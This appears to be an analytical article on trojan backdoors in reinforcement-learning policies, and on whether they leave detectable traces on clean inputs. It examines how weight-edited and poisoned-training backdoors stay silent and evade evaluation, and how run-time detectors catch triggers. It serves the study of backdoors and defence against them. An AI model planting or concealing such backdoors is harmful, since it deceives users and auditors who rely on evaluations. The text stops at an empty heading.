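# Whether trojan backdoors in neural network policies leave detectable effects on clean inputs

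## What it means for a backdoor to have no effect on clean inputs

A trojan backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model, and that a particular input pattern, the trigger, switches on. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers and later in reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error to control a robot, a vehicle or a game character. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) first demonstrated a backdoor in reinforcement learning, using agents that played Atari games well until a three-by-three-pixel patch appeared in the corner of the screen.

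Papers on these attacks usually claim that the backdoor leaves behaviour unchanged when the trigger is absent. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), working with a physical wheeled robot, write that backdoored policies "behave normally under clean inputs". Whether this is true depends on what counts as normal and which policy the backdoored one is compared with.

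### A small example

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, built several simple games for studying backdoors. In one, Randomized LavaWorld, an agent must cross an 11-by-11 grid to reach a green goal. Ten randomly placed squares contain lava, which is fatal to step into. At each step the agent sees the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it and can move forward, turn left or turn right.

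The agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Here the function is a neural network. Between its input and its output lie hidden layers, rows of simple units (neurons) that each compute a number from the layer before. An episode is one attempt at the game. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards discounted, so that a policy $\pi$ has the expected return

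$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The only reward in LavaWorld comes at the goal and equals $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, where $T$ is the step limit. With a limit of 100, an agent that arrives at step 20 earns 0.82 before any discounting. An agent that dies earns nothing.

In one version, the trigger is a cross of five lava squares, and the backdoored agent walks into it. Every view without the cross is a clean input. Since the lava is placed at random, a cross can also appear by chance, and if the agent then walks into it, the backdoor is working as designed. Leakage, or residual influence, is instead any effect of the backdoor on activations, actions or returns when no trigger is present. It would most obviously start in the backdoor pathway, meaning the neurons, weights or activation directions that carry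 the trigger's signal to the output.

An attacker wants a backdoored policy to behave well on clean inputs because a sensible user will test it before deploying it. In the scenario that *PNAct* (2025) describes, a user outsources the training of a policy or downloads a finished one, then deploys it directly or after some fine-tuning. Ashcraft and colleagues chose trigger patterns that rarely occur by chance, because a frequent trigger would lower the evaluation scores and let the victim notice the backdoor before deployment. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, make the same point about classifiers with the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model. The bank checks accuracy on a sample of held-out applications, and the model passes because the doctored applications it would wrongly approve are too rare to show up in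 the sample.

The attacker has a motive to preserve whatever the victim measures, which is mostly the score. The attacker has no such motive to preserve individual actions or hidden-layer activations.

### Four meanings of isolation

Some definitions of a backdoored policy rule out any effect on clean inputs. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a defence for reinforcement-learning agents, defines a backdoored policy as one that follows a failing policy when triggered and a normal, well-trained policy otherwise. Under this definition, a policy whose backdoor also changed its behaviour on clean inputs would not count as backdoored. As a testable claim, "the backdoor is isolated" can mean four different things.

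A backdoor having no effect on clean inputs can mean that the backdoored policy earns the same average return on clean episodes as a normally trained one. Kiourti and colleagues define the attacker's aim as keeping the difference between these returns below some small $\epsilon$. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) note that stealth can be defined in several ways and choose a somewhat stricter definition. They compare the two policies' expected returns from each state onwards and average the absolute differences, so that a loss in one state cannot cancel a gain in another.

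It can mean that the action probabilities are the same in every clean state. The usual yardstick is the total variation distance, which Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, write for two policies in a state $s$ as

$$W(\pi,\pi'|s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)|.$$

The distance $W$ is 0 when the policies agree completely and 1 when they never choose the same action. A small average of $W$ over states is a weaker claim than a small $W$ in every state. A policy that takes a wrong action in one state out of a thousand has an average distance of only 0.001, even though that state can be a dangerous one, such as the square next to the lava.

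The third meaning is that, within a single network, the backdoor's pathway makes no causal contribution on clean inputs. We can test this by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what that part contributes. If the claim holds, switching off the pathway does not change the network's output on any clean input.

The last is indistinguishability, the claim that no test within stated limits on access and computing time can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones. Goldwasser and colleagues formally defined this property, which compares the distributions of models that the two methods produce.

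Only one of these claims implies another without further assumptions. If two policies have equal action probabilities in every clean state, they generate the same clean episodes with the same frequencies, so their returns must be equal. Equal returns do not imply equal action probabilities. Suppose a LavaWorld agent starts out facing directly away from the goal, so that it can turn to face the goal with either two left turns or two right turns. A policy that always makes the two left turns and an otherwise identical policy that always makes the two right turns earn the same return, but $W$ in that starting state is 1.

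Training without a backdoor also often changes a policy's actions without changing its return. Schaul and colleagues studied ordinary Atari agents that estimate the value of each action and take the best one. A single learning update changed the preferred action in about 5% of states, even late in training when performance had stopped changing. Equal returns are therefore weak evidence that two policies choose the same actions, and finding different actions in a few per cent of states does little to show that one of them has a backdoor.

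The causal claim can be true when the behavioural ones are false, because installing a backdoor can overwrite neurons the agent relied on. Take a toy network with two hidden neurons, A and B, which each output 1 when lava lies directly ahead and 0 otherwise. The score for moving forward is $2 - 1.5A - 1.5B$, the score for turning is 0, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. With lava ahead, forward scores −1 and the agent turns. Now suppose an attacker converts B into a trigger detector that outputs 0 on every clean input and a large number when the cross appears, so that a triggered agent spins on the spot. Switching B off changes nothing on clean inputs, because its output there is already 0. But the agent needed the original B to avoid lava. With lava ahead and no cross present, forward now scores 0.5 and the agent walks into the lava, so both its actions and its returns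 on clean inputs have changed.

Alternatively, B might keep its old response to lava and also gain a response to the cross. This network acts exactly as the original did in every clean state, but switching B off makes the agent die in the lava. B makes a large causal contribution on clean inputs, but it made the same contribution before the backdoor was added, so the backdoor has changed nothing on those inputs. Damage under ablation shows that the network uses these neurons, but determining whether the backdoor changed that use requires a comparison with another network.

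Two policies can act identically but differ internally, even when neither has been tampered with. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert in a small taxi game, varying only the random seed. They compared the policies on every state each one could reach, rather than on sampled episodes. Eighty-two of the policies behaved identically and finished five taxi jobs with certainty, but the ranking of input features by importance still differed between them. Gross and colleagues then gave longer tasks to five of these policies whose rankings differed. At seven jobs, two never finished, one always did, and the other two finished with probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.94. The policies' earlier agreement had covered only the states reachable in the five-job task. A policy that matches its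 reference on an evaluator's test episodes could likewise diverge on clean inputs from a slightly different task, whether or not it has a backdoor.

A backdoored policy can take the same action as the original on every clean input and still be distinguishable from an honestly trained policy. For example, someone who inspects the weights may well notice a neuron that reads nine pixels in one corner and ignores the rest of the screen, even if that neuron never affects a clean action. A backdoored policy can also be indistinguishable from honestly trained ones when its clean actions differ from the original's. Suppose honest training and the attacker's procedure each produce left-turning agents half the time and right-turning agents the other half. The direction of the turn then carries no information about tampering. But if the original turned left and the returned policy turns right, an owner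 who kept a copy of the original can see that something has changed.

### Which policy to compare with

Each of these claims needs a reference policy, and the literature uses at least three.

The most natural reference is the policy before tampering, because comparing against it shows what the attack did to this policy, which is what a user cares about. This reference exists only when the attacker modified a finished network. When the attacker interferes with training from the start, as in the attacks of Kiourti and colleagues, there is no untampered version, and any "original" is a separate training run whose behavior also differs by chance.

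A backdoored policy can also be compared with the pruned policy, which is the original policy without the neurons that the backdoor later uses. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for an attack that edits the weights of a trained policy. Its first result is that the backdoored and pruned policies have equal expected return on clean inputs. In the toy network, the pruned policy is the one without B. The silent-pathway version matches it perfectly, and both walk into the lava. Equality with the pruned policy shows that the pathway is silent, but not what the network lost when those neurons were repurposed. The paper addresses that loss separately by giving an upper bound on the gap in return between the original and pruned policies. This bound need not be zero, so the two results together do not show that the backdoored policy equals the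 original.

The third choice of reference is a set of honestly trained policies. Rathbun and colleagues define stealth by comparison with policies drawn from the normal training algorithm, and the white-box definition of Goldwasser and colleagues does the same for classifiers. A set shows how much honest policies vary. Of the 100 taxi policies, all trained on the same examples, the 18 outside the largest group did not reliably finish five jobs. Anyone who used one of those 18 as the sole reference would have drawn odd conclusions about a sound policy. However, comparison with a set can miss a real effect of the backdoor that is smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs, even though comparison with the original policy would reveal it.

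In their definition, Kiourti and colleagues also require that a normally trained policy perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise, the "trigger" may be a natural trojan, a weakness that ordinary training produced without an attacker.

### What the evaluator has in hand

An auditor's access often limits the choice of reference. Theoretical work distinguishes two levels of access, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes for Goldwasser and colleagues' classifier results. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box auditor also has all the weights and the training data. For policies, access to the original model and to the trigger matters at least as much.

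| In the evaluator's hands | Tests on clean inputs that it allows |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Average returns; actions in chosen states, and their probabilities if the system reveals them |
| The weights | Reading hidden activations; ablating suspected neurons |
| The original model | State-by-state comparison of actions; with both sets of weights, comparison of internals |
| The trigger | Locating the pathway by contrast; sorting clean inputs from triggered ones; building inputs that resemble the trigger |

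An evaluator who does not know the trigger cannot be certain that a given input is clean, but if the trigger is rare, they can safely assume that nearly all ordinary inputs are. Researchers who plant their own backdoors usually have everything in the table, while a user who downloaded a policy may have only the weights. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender like that user, who has the final policy but lacks the resources to retrain it. The method also needs statistics from clean runs, so someone must first know that those runs were clean.

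### Traces on clean inputs and detection at run time

A detector can succeed even if the backdoor has no effect on clean inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) separates two tasks: flagging a particular input as the trigger while the model is running, and flagging a model as backdoored without being given a particular input. The paper studies the first task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which pair it received. The backdoored function must agree with the original on almost all inputs. A defender who wins has recognised the trigger at work, which is possible even when the two functions agree on every clean input.

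Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a run-time detector of this type and tested it on image classifiers and language models. It repeatedly makes small changes to the weights and records whether the model's loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on a small set of trusted clean inputs. When the new input contains the trigger, the two losses move out of step. On backdoored language models the detector reached an AUC of at least 0.98, where AUC is the probability that it scores a random triggered input above a random clean one and 0.5 is chance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that this works because a stealthy backdoor must sit in directions of weight space where changes barely affect clean predictions. If they are right, the detector relies on the separation between the backdoor and normal processing,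 so its success is at least as consistent with a well-isolated backdoor as with one that leaks into clean behavior.

*BehaviorGuard* shows how easily detecting a backdoor from clean behaviour can be confused with detecting its trigger. Yu and colleagues claim that backdoored policies leak on clean inputs, shifting their action probabilities in detectable ways "even in the absence of triggers". Their score measures how far the current action probabilities are from the averages in clean runs, and it reaches an AUC above 0.90 on Atari games. But they introduce that experiment as a test of whether the method identifies trigger activations, and their account of the single-agent method describes the backdoored policy as "indistinguishable from a clean model on benign inputs". A score that jumps when the trigger appears would do well in such a test even if the policy behaved exactly like a policy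 without a backdoor on clean inputs.

To test for leakage with the same score, one would run the backdoored policies and a set of policies without backdoors only on clean episodes, and check whether the score still differs between the two groups.

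## How a backdoor pathway can stay silent, and what the proof of isolation covers

Vyas and colleagues make the most explicit argument that a backdoor leaves clean behaviour unchanged, in a paper on weight-editing attacks published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. Their attack, InfrectroRL, edits one neuron in each layer of a trained policy so that together these neurons carry a signal from the trigger to an action the attacker chose. Because the pathway consists of a few known neurons, we can work out exactly when it is active. When a backdoor emerges from poisoned training, its pathway isn't known in advance and may run through many neurons that also do other work. The edited policy is therefore close to a best case for isolating a backdoor from clean behaviour.

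*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used the same design on image classifiers. It explains the conditions under which the backdoor pathway stays silent more fully than the policy paper does, and reports how often ordinary images activated it.

### When the pathway is silent

The pathway begins with a neuron in the first layer that acts as a switch. It reads only the pixels that the trigger covers. Let $s_n$ be the brightness of pixel $n$ in state $s$, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let $w_n$ be the weight the neuron gives to that pixel, and let $b$ be a constant called the bias. The neuron applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Its output is

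$$q(s) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_n w_n s_n + b\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the trigger's pixels only.

Now let $\Delta_n$ be the trigger's own brightness at pixel $n$, and let $\lambda = \sum_n w_n \Delta_n + b$ be the neuron's output when the full trigger is present. This number is positive, or the trigger would do nothing. For any other state, substituting for $b$ gives

$$\sum_n w_n s_n + b = \lambda - \sum_n w_n(\Delta_n - s_n).$$

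In this design the trigger is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. No pixel can be whiter than white or blacker than black, so every term $w_n(\Delta_n - s_n)$ is zero or positive and equals $|w_n|\,|s_n - \Delta_n|$. The output becomes

$$q(s) = \max(0,\; \lambda - D(s)), \qquad D(s) = \sum_n |w_n|\,|s_n - \Delta_n|.$$

Here $D(s)$ is the weighted distance of the state from the trigger. When $D(s)$ is at least $\lambda$, the neuron outputs exactly 0. When $D(s)$ is smaller, the neuron is active, and its output rises towards $\lambda$ as the state approaches the trigger.

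If a trigger consists of four white pixels with weights of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a clean frame with brightness 0.95 at all four pixels has a distance of 0.2 from the trigger, and the neuron outputs 0. A frame with brightness 0.98 there has a distance of 0.08, and the neuron outputs 0.02.

Whether the pathway stays exactly silent depends on the trigger's pixels having extreme values. If one trigger pixel were mid-grey, at 0.5, with a weight of 1, a white pixel there would make the sum 0.5 higher than the trigger pixel does. A clean frame could then activate the neuron more strongly than the trigger does.

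The pathway's silence also depends on the ReLU. Some networks instead use GELU, a smoother function that gives small negative outputs, down to about −0.17, where a ReLU gives 0. Cao and colleagues expect this to have little effect on classification, since most of these outputs would be close to 0. But if a policy samples its actions, their probabilities can change even when the most likely action stays the same. If the pathway's last weight is 10, an output of −0.17 on a clean input lowers the score of the attacker's action by 1.7 and raises every other action's score by the same amount. The hyperbolic tangent, which is common in robot-control policies, outputs 0 only when its input is 0, so a switch built on it would almost never be exactly silent.

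When the first neuron is silent, the rest of the pathway must be silent too. In the classifier design, each later neuron receives input only from the pathway neuron before it and has a bias of 0, so if the first neuron outputs 0, all the later ones do as well. Vyas and colleagues write the corresponding equation for triggered inputs. If a later neuron kept some of its old incoming weights, ordinary features of the screen could activate it even when the first neuron was silent.

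### Clean states close to the trigger

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a clean input can activate the switch if its pixels closely match the trigger's. How often this happens depends on the inputs the agent receives.

Suppose the frames are pure noise, so that each of the four pixels is independent and equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1. The four distances from the trigger are then independent and uniform as well, and the neuron is active when they add up to less than 0.1. The probability is the volume of a small corner of a four-dimensional cube:

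$$P(D(s) < \lambda) = \frac{\lambda^4}{4!} = \frac{0.1^4}{24} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{-6}.$$

This is about 4 activations per million frames. Vyas and colleagues evaluated their Atari agents over 150 episodes. If each episode lasted 5,000 frames, that would be 750,000 frames, with about three activations. An evaluator who ran only 75,000 frames would have a 73% chance of seeing none.

Cao and colleagues get a looser bound in a similar example. With the settings above, their formula would give a bound 16 times higher, because it counts points on every side of the trigger, while a trigger at the very end of each pixel's range can have points on only one side in each of the four dimensions. The number of trigger pixels affects the bound far more than this factor does. For a trigger of 16 pixels, their bound is about 3 in a billion, even with $\lambda$ raised to 1.

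The corner of a real game screen may never change, in which case the noise model's 4 in a million chance of a match does not apply. If the corner is always black, a trigger of four white pixels has a distance of 4 in every frame, so the neuron never activates. A trigger with some black and some white pixels also never matches, because each white pixel adds 1 to the distance. A trigger of four black pixels would match every frame, so the switch would always be on.

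Screens that change in a structured way fall between these cases. If the corner displays the score, one digit might match the trigger and keep the switch on for as long as that digit is showing. An evaluation with many frames may still cover such cases poorly, since 750,000 frames might contain only a few dozen different corner images.

The argument changes again for convolutional networks, the usual choice for Atari. A convolutional filter applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, so a switch made from a filter exists at all of them. Cao and colleagues found that their trigger still worked when they moved it elsewhere in the image. A clean patch that resembles the trigger could likewise activate the pathway from other parts of the screen, so a black corner no longer guarantees that the pathway stays silent. On a screen of noise, a filter that covers 400 separate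 positions would be active somewhere in about one frame in 600, or 1,250 times in 750,000 frames. On a game screen, a small all-white trigger could match the inside of any large enough white object.

The best direct counts come from classifiers. Cao and colleagues edited ten image classifiers and recorded how many clean test images activated the pathway. No images activated it in nine of the classifiers, and one of 10,000 test images did in the tenth, which was trained on pictures of clothing. Across all ten, the pathway activated once in about 185,000 tests.

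These counts support the claim that a pathway can be silent on nearly all ordinary photographs, but a policy makes many more decisions than there are images in a classifier's test set. If a pathway never activates on 10,000 images, its true activation rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a pathway in a policy would activate about 225 times in 750,000 frames.

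The counts also depend on $\lambda$. When Cao and colleagues raised $\lambda$ past a threshold, accuracy on clean images fell because those images began to activate the pathway. Vyas and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ and found no effect on the return. They attribute this to the pathway always being active on triggered inputs, so the result concerns the strength of the attack, not behavior on clean frames.

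### Amplification in later layers

A near-trigger frame activates the switch only weakly, but later layers multiply the signal by a total factor $g$. In Cao and colleagues' classifiers, the switch outputs 0.1 for a triggered image by default, and $g$ is 1,000. The pathway therefore adds 100 to the score of the attacker's class and subtracts 100 from every other score.

If a clean input produces a first-layer output of $a$, the attacker's class gains $2ga$, or $2{,}000a$, on each rival class. Networks of this kind exponentiate scores to get probabilities, so a gain of $x$ multiplies the odds by $e^x$. An output of 0.0005, or 1/200 of the triggered value, multiplies the odds by 2.7, and an output of 0.005 multiplies them by about 22,000.

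With these settings, when a policy faces the noise screen, the switch's output averages $\lambda/5$, or 0.02, across the frames that activate it, which gives the attacker's action a gain of 40. The gain exceeds 10 in about 81% of these frames. Nearly every activation would therefore be a false activation, in which the policy carries out the backdoor behaviour on a clean input. Small shifts in probability would be even rarer.

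Averaged over all clean frames, the total variation distance between the edited policy and the same policy without its pathway would be at most about 4 in a million, but in a few frames it could be close to 1. An average over sampled states would therefore almost certainly miss the effect, while a search among near-trigger inputs would have a good chance of finding it. Experiments on trained agents test whether trained backdoors also respond to near-trigger inputs.

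A false activation also does more harm in a policy than in a classifier, because a classifier's error on one image doesn't affect the next. An agent that steps into lava because of one frame loses the rest of the episode, and an agent that merely turns the wrong way continues from a state it would not otherwise have reached.

### Useful work lost to overwriting

Even a pathway that is silent on every clean input can change clean behaviour, because the network loses what those neurons did before the attacker took them over. For example, the toy lava network lost neuron B in this way.

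The classifier results let us separate this loss from false activations. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the edit reduced the accuracy of one network from 76.13% to 73.51% and of a larger one from 77.38% to 74.70%, a net loss of about 1,300 correct answers in each. None of the 50,000 clean test images activated the pathway in either network, so false activations cannot explain the drop, and the edit must have removed something the networks used.

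Cao and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's complexity is the reason, since a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to matter in a harder task. Losses elsewhere were smaller. A small fully connected network for handwritten digits lost about one percentage point from giving up one of its 32 hidden neurons, and a network for traffic signs lost only 0.04 points.

The doctoral thesis *Adversarial backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) connects high clean performance to overparameterisation, meaning that networks have more parameters than their task needs. It argues that an attacker can often take over a neuron without much loss because other neurons do similar work. This explanation is plausible and fits the classifier results, but it describes a tendency, and whether a particular neuron is spare depends on the network and the task. A neuron that matters only in a rare and dangerous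 state would seem spare in most evaluations.

Unlike false activation, overwriting a neuron changes the policy's behaviour wherever that neuron used to be active, which need not be related to the trigger. The changes may be small, spread over many states and visible in ordinary play. An evaluator who tests only near-trigger inputs could miss them completely. They are also hard to attribute to a backdoor without the original policy, because an honest developer who pruned the same neuron to save memory would produce the same behaviour on clean inputs.

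### Lemma 1: equality with the pruned policy

Vyas and colleagues state the equality between the backdoored and pruned policies as Lemma 1, and the limit on what pruning costs as Theorem 2. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the original policy, $\pi_{\theta_b}$ for the backdoored one and $\pi_{\theta_p}$ for the pruned one. According to Lemma 1, on clean inputs

$$J(\pi_{\theta_b}) = J(\pi_{\theta_p}).$$

A neuron that outputs 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, so deleting it leaves the network's output unchanged. If the whole pathway outputs 0 in every clean state, then the backdoored and pruned policies have the same action probabilities in those states, and therefore the same average return.

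This argument assumes that the backdoor pathway stays silent, which is what a sceptic would want proved. Cao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their corresponding theorem, which covers only inputs that cannot activate the pathway. Vyas and colleagues state Lemma 1 for clean inputs in general, although their silence condition allows some clean inputs to activate the switch. The appendix to their preprint contains proofs of Theorem 2 and three supporting lemmas, but not of Lemma 1.

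Lemma 1 is true if we add the missing condition that $D(s) \geq \lambda$ in every clean state the policy can reach, and that the later pathway neurons receive no other input. It is then stronger than it appears, because it gives equal action probabilities as well as equal returns.

We can also estimate what happens when silence occasionally fails. Let $p$ be the largest probability, at any one step, that the pruned policy is in a clean state that would activate the switch. The two policies behave identically until the first such state. By step $t$, counting from 0, their episodes have parted with a probability of at most $(t+1)p$. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the returns can differ by no more than

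$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (t+1)\,p\,r_{\max} = \frac{p\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and the noise screen's $p$ of 4.2 in a million, this bound is $0.042\,r_{\max}$. The largest possible return is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,r_{\max}$, so the returns differ by at most 0.042% of that maximum. Lemma 1's claim about returns is therefore almost exactly true here, even though the policies disagree almost completely in a few frames. If a common object on the screen matched the trigger, $p$ could be close to 1 and the inequality would guarantee nothing.

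### Theorem 2: the gap between the original and pruned policies

Theorem 2 concerns the loss from pruning, and so addresses the problem of overwritten neurons. It applies to policies whose action is a number, such as a steering angle. The policy draws this number from a normal distribution with mean $f(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and a network with one hidden layer computes the mean. The theorem states that

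$$|J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\theta_p})| \leq \frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta + \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{B_j}{\sigma_f}, \qquad B_j = L_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{H} |W_{2,i}\,W_{1,ij}|.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $J$ | Expected discounted return |
| $r_{\max}$ | Largest reward in a single step |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor |
| $\delta$ | Upper limit on how much the two policies' next-state probabilities differ, as a total variation distance averaged over the states they visit |
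| $\sigma_f$ | Standard deviation of the action around its mean |
| $j$ | The input that the proof disconnects from the network |
| $H$ | Number of hidden neurons |
| $W_{1,ij}$ | Weight from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$ |
| $W_{2,i}$ | Weight from hidden neuron $i$ to the output |
| $L_\phi$ | Steepest slope of the hidden neurons' activation function (1 for a ReLU) |
| $B_j$ | Upper limit on how far disconnecting input $j$ can move the mean action, with inputs between 0 and 1 |

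Two policies can earn different returns only if they visit different states or take different actions in the same state, and the proof bounds these two effects separately. The distributions over states start out equal and drift apart by at most $\delta$ per step, so after $t$ steps they differ by at most $t\delta$. Summing this with discounting gives the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The actions differ because the mean has moved by up to $B_j$. A shift of that size matters less when the policy's actions are already noisy, so the proof divides it by $\sigma_f$. This bound is the same at every step, so summing it with discounting gives a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

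The result has the right general shape, since smaller weights on the removed part lead to a smaller possible loss. For ordinary discount factors, however, it guarantees very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is

$$r_{\max}\left[19{,}800\,\delta + 200\,\frac{B_j}{\sigma_f}\right].$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the returns of any two policies differ by at most $100\,r_{\max}$. The first term of the bound alone reaches that limit when $\delta$ is about 0.005, and the second does when $B_j/\sigma_f$ is 0.5. Above either value, the theorem adds nothing to what the reward range already guarantees. For example, a network with 64 hidden ReLU neurons, each with a weight product of 0.01, has a $B_j$ of 0.64, which exceeds the second threshold if $\sigma_f$ is 1. Even with $\delta$ at 0.001 and $B_j/\sigma_f$ at 0.1, the bound allows the pruned policy to lose about 40% of the largest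 possible return.

In practice the two quantities are linked, because policies that act differently tend to reach different states. If every difference in action shows up in the next state and the mean action moves by the full $B_j$, then $\delta$ is about $0.4\,B_j/\sigma_f$ for small shifts, and the bound becomes uninformative once $B_j/\sigma_f$ reaches roughly 0.012. The theorem takes $\delta$ as given and includes no method for calculating it from the weights, so a user would have to measure it by running both policies, and could then compare their returns directly.

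Part of the looseness comes from the inequalities used in the proof. Tighter versions would raise the two limits to 2 for $B_j/\sigma_f$ and about 0.01 for $\delta$. The formula can also fail when rewards are negative. In a task whose rewards run from −1 to 0, $r_{\max}$ is 0, so the formula would imply that both policies always earn the same return. Replacing $r_{\max}$ with the largest absolute reward fixes this.

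A more serious problem is that Theorem 2 and Lemma 1 concern different pruned policies. The policy in Lemma 1 lacks the neurons on the backdoor pathway. Theorem 2 relies on Lemma 5, which keeps every neuron but disconnects one input, pixel $j$, from all the hidden neurons. $B_j$ measures the effect of removing a pixel, which can be completely different from the effect of removing a neuron.

Suppose the original policy ignores the corner of the screen, so all its weights from the corner pixels are 0. An attacker puts the trigger in that corner and repurposes a hidden neuron that used to track an approaching car. $B_j$ is 0 for each corner pixel, and disconnecting those pixels changes nothing. But the backdoored policy has lost the neuron that tracked the car, so its clean return could fall sharply. Chaining Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 would lead to the false conclusion that the return is unchanged.

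The proof can be corrected for a network with one hidden layer. Removing hidden neuron $k$ changes the mean action by $W_{2,k}$ times that neuron's output. If $C_k$ is the largest absolute value of this product over clean states, then $C_k$ can replace $B_j$, and the rest of the proof holds. The large multipliers would still weaken the resulting bound, but it would apply to the neuron that the attacker overwrote.

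The theorem also does not cover the Atari experiments. It concerns a continuous action with normally distributed noise, whereas the Atari agents choose from a short list of joystick moves. Vyas and colleagues note that the result extends easily to fully connected networks with more layers, and that other action distributions are possible, though with a less direct link to the weights. They leave convolutional networks to future research. The Atari results, with clean-performance ratios between 85% and 100%, are therefore separate evidence about returns in six games.

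### Proofs about optimal policies

When an attacker poisons the training process, nobody selects neurons for a pathway, so a proof of isolation must take another form. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues treat poisoned training as a second game with the same rules as the original, except that the trigger sometimes appears and the attacker alters some rewards. They prove results about the policies that are optimal in this second game.

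Poisoning can distort clean behaviour even when training succeeds perfectly. In earlier attacks, including that of Kiourti and colleagues, the agent received a fixed bonus for taking the attacker's action in a triggered state. Rathbun and colleagues describe a small game in which an agent can reach the finish by a slow route or a better, faster one. The bonus makes the slow route optimal, because a longer journey gives the agent more chances to collect it. The agent therefore learns to take the slow route on clean inputs too.

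The SleeperNets design adjusts the altered rewards to cancel this side effect. Let $V_\pi^M(s)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards in the original game $M$, and let $V_\pi^{M'}(s)$ be the same quantity in the poisoned game $M'$. Rathbun and colleagues prove that

$$V_\pi^{M'}(s) = V_\pi^{M}(s)$$

for every clean state and every policy. If all policies keep their values, they also keep their ranking, so a policy is optimal from clean states in the poisoned game exactly when it is optimal in the original. A companion theorem shows that a policy is optimal in triggered states exactly when it always takes the attacker's action there. The poisoned game therefore has an optimum that combines perfect clean play with a completely reliable backdoor.

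A later paper by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), restricts the attacker to rewards within the game's normal range. The result for optimal policies still holds under this restriction, but a suboptimal policy can now have a higher value in the poisoned game than in the original, though never a lower one. In a triggered state, the attacker's action leads wherever the best action would have led, so a suboptimal policy sometimes gets better outcomes than the same choices would bring in the original game. A learner that has not yet reached the optimum may therefore rank two policies differently than it would in unpoisoned training.

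These theorems assume that triggered states and clean states never overlap. LavaWorld violates this assumption because a cross of lava can appear by chance. In SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues note that an attack can still succeed in practice if triggered states are rare enough in the ordinary game.

A larger limitation is that the theorems don't establish that a network of limited size will learn a perfectly isolated policy in a limited amount of training, only that such a policy exists, at least in terms of returns. An optimal policy is an idealization, which we can think of as a table with a separate entry for each state, so the entry for a triggered state can change without changing the entry for a nearly identical clean state. A neural network computes its responses to both states with the same weights, so training that shifts the triggered response can also shift the clean one in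 the same direction.

Reaching an optimum also would not determine which actions the policy takes, because many games have several optimal policies. In LavaWorld, for example, agents that turn around by going left and agents that turn around by going right are both optimal. Poisoned training could change which optimal action the policy takes in every clean state where there is a tie, and the theorems would still hold.

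The practical attacks also only approximate the games in the proofs. The cancellation in SleeperNets requires the exact value of the current policy, but the attacker has to estimate it from finished episodes. In the inception attack, Rathbun and colleagues estimate which actions are best and use a stronger reward change than the one they analyse, because it made the backdoor more reliable. They also keep the compensating change to the previous reward within the normal range, so the cancellation can be incomplete. Each approximation can leave some of the attacker's influence in the values of clean states.

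In theory, the proportion of training steps poisoned does not affect which clean behaviour is optimal, but Rathbun and colleagues warn that poisoning more steps may reduce a trained network's performance on the ordinary task. Their results vary by game. In Frogger the average clean score was 438 with 0.1% of the steps poisoned and 392 with 0.3%, while in Q\*bert it was slightly higher at the higher rate.

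## Comparing returns on clean episodes

Equal returns don't show that two policies behave the same. The LavaWorld agents that turn left or right towards the same goal, for instance, earn equal returns with different actions. Yet researchers who argue for isolation usually do so because a backdoored policy and a benign one earn similar average returns on clean episodes, from which they conclude that the backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) requires the backdoored policy to match the optimal policy's expected return in the clean game, and states that this ensures it "behaves the same as the clean policy when no attack happens".

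Comparing returns is still worthwhile because it requires only running the policy and measures what the policy's owner probably cares about most. A backdoor that often caused serious mistakes on clean inputs would lower the average return, so a close match between well-measured averages for the backdoored and clean policies rules out such a backdoor. What else the comparison rules out depends on how precisely the returns were measured, which varies widely between published studies.

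### Running the comparison

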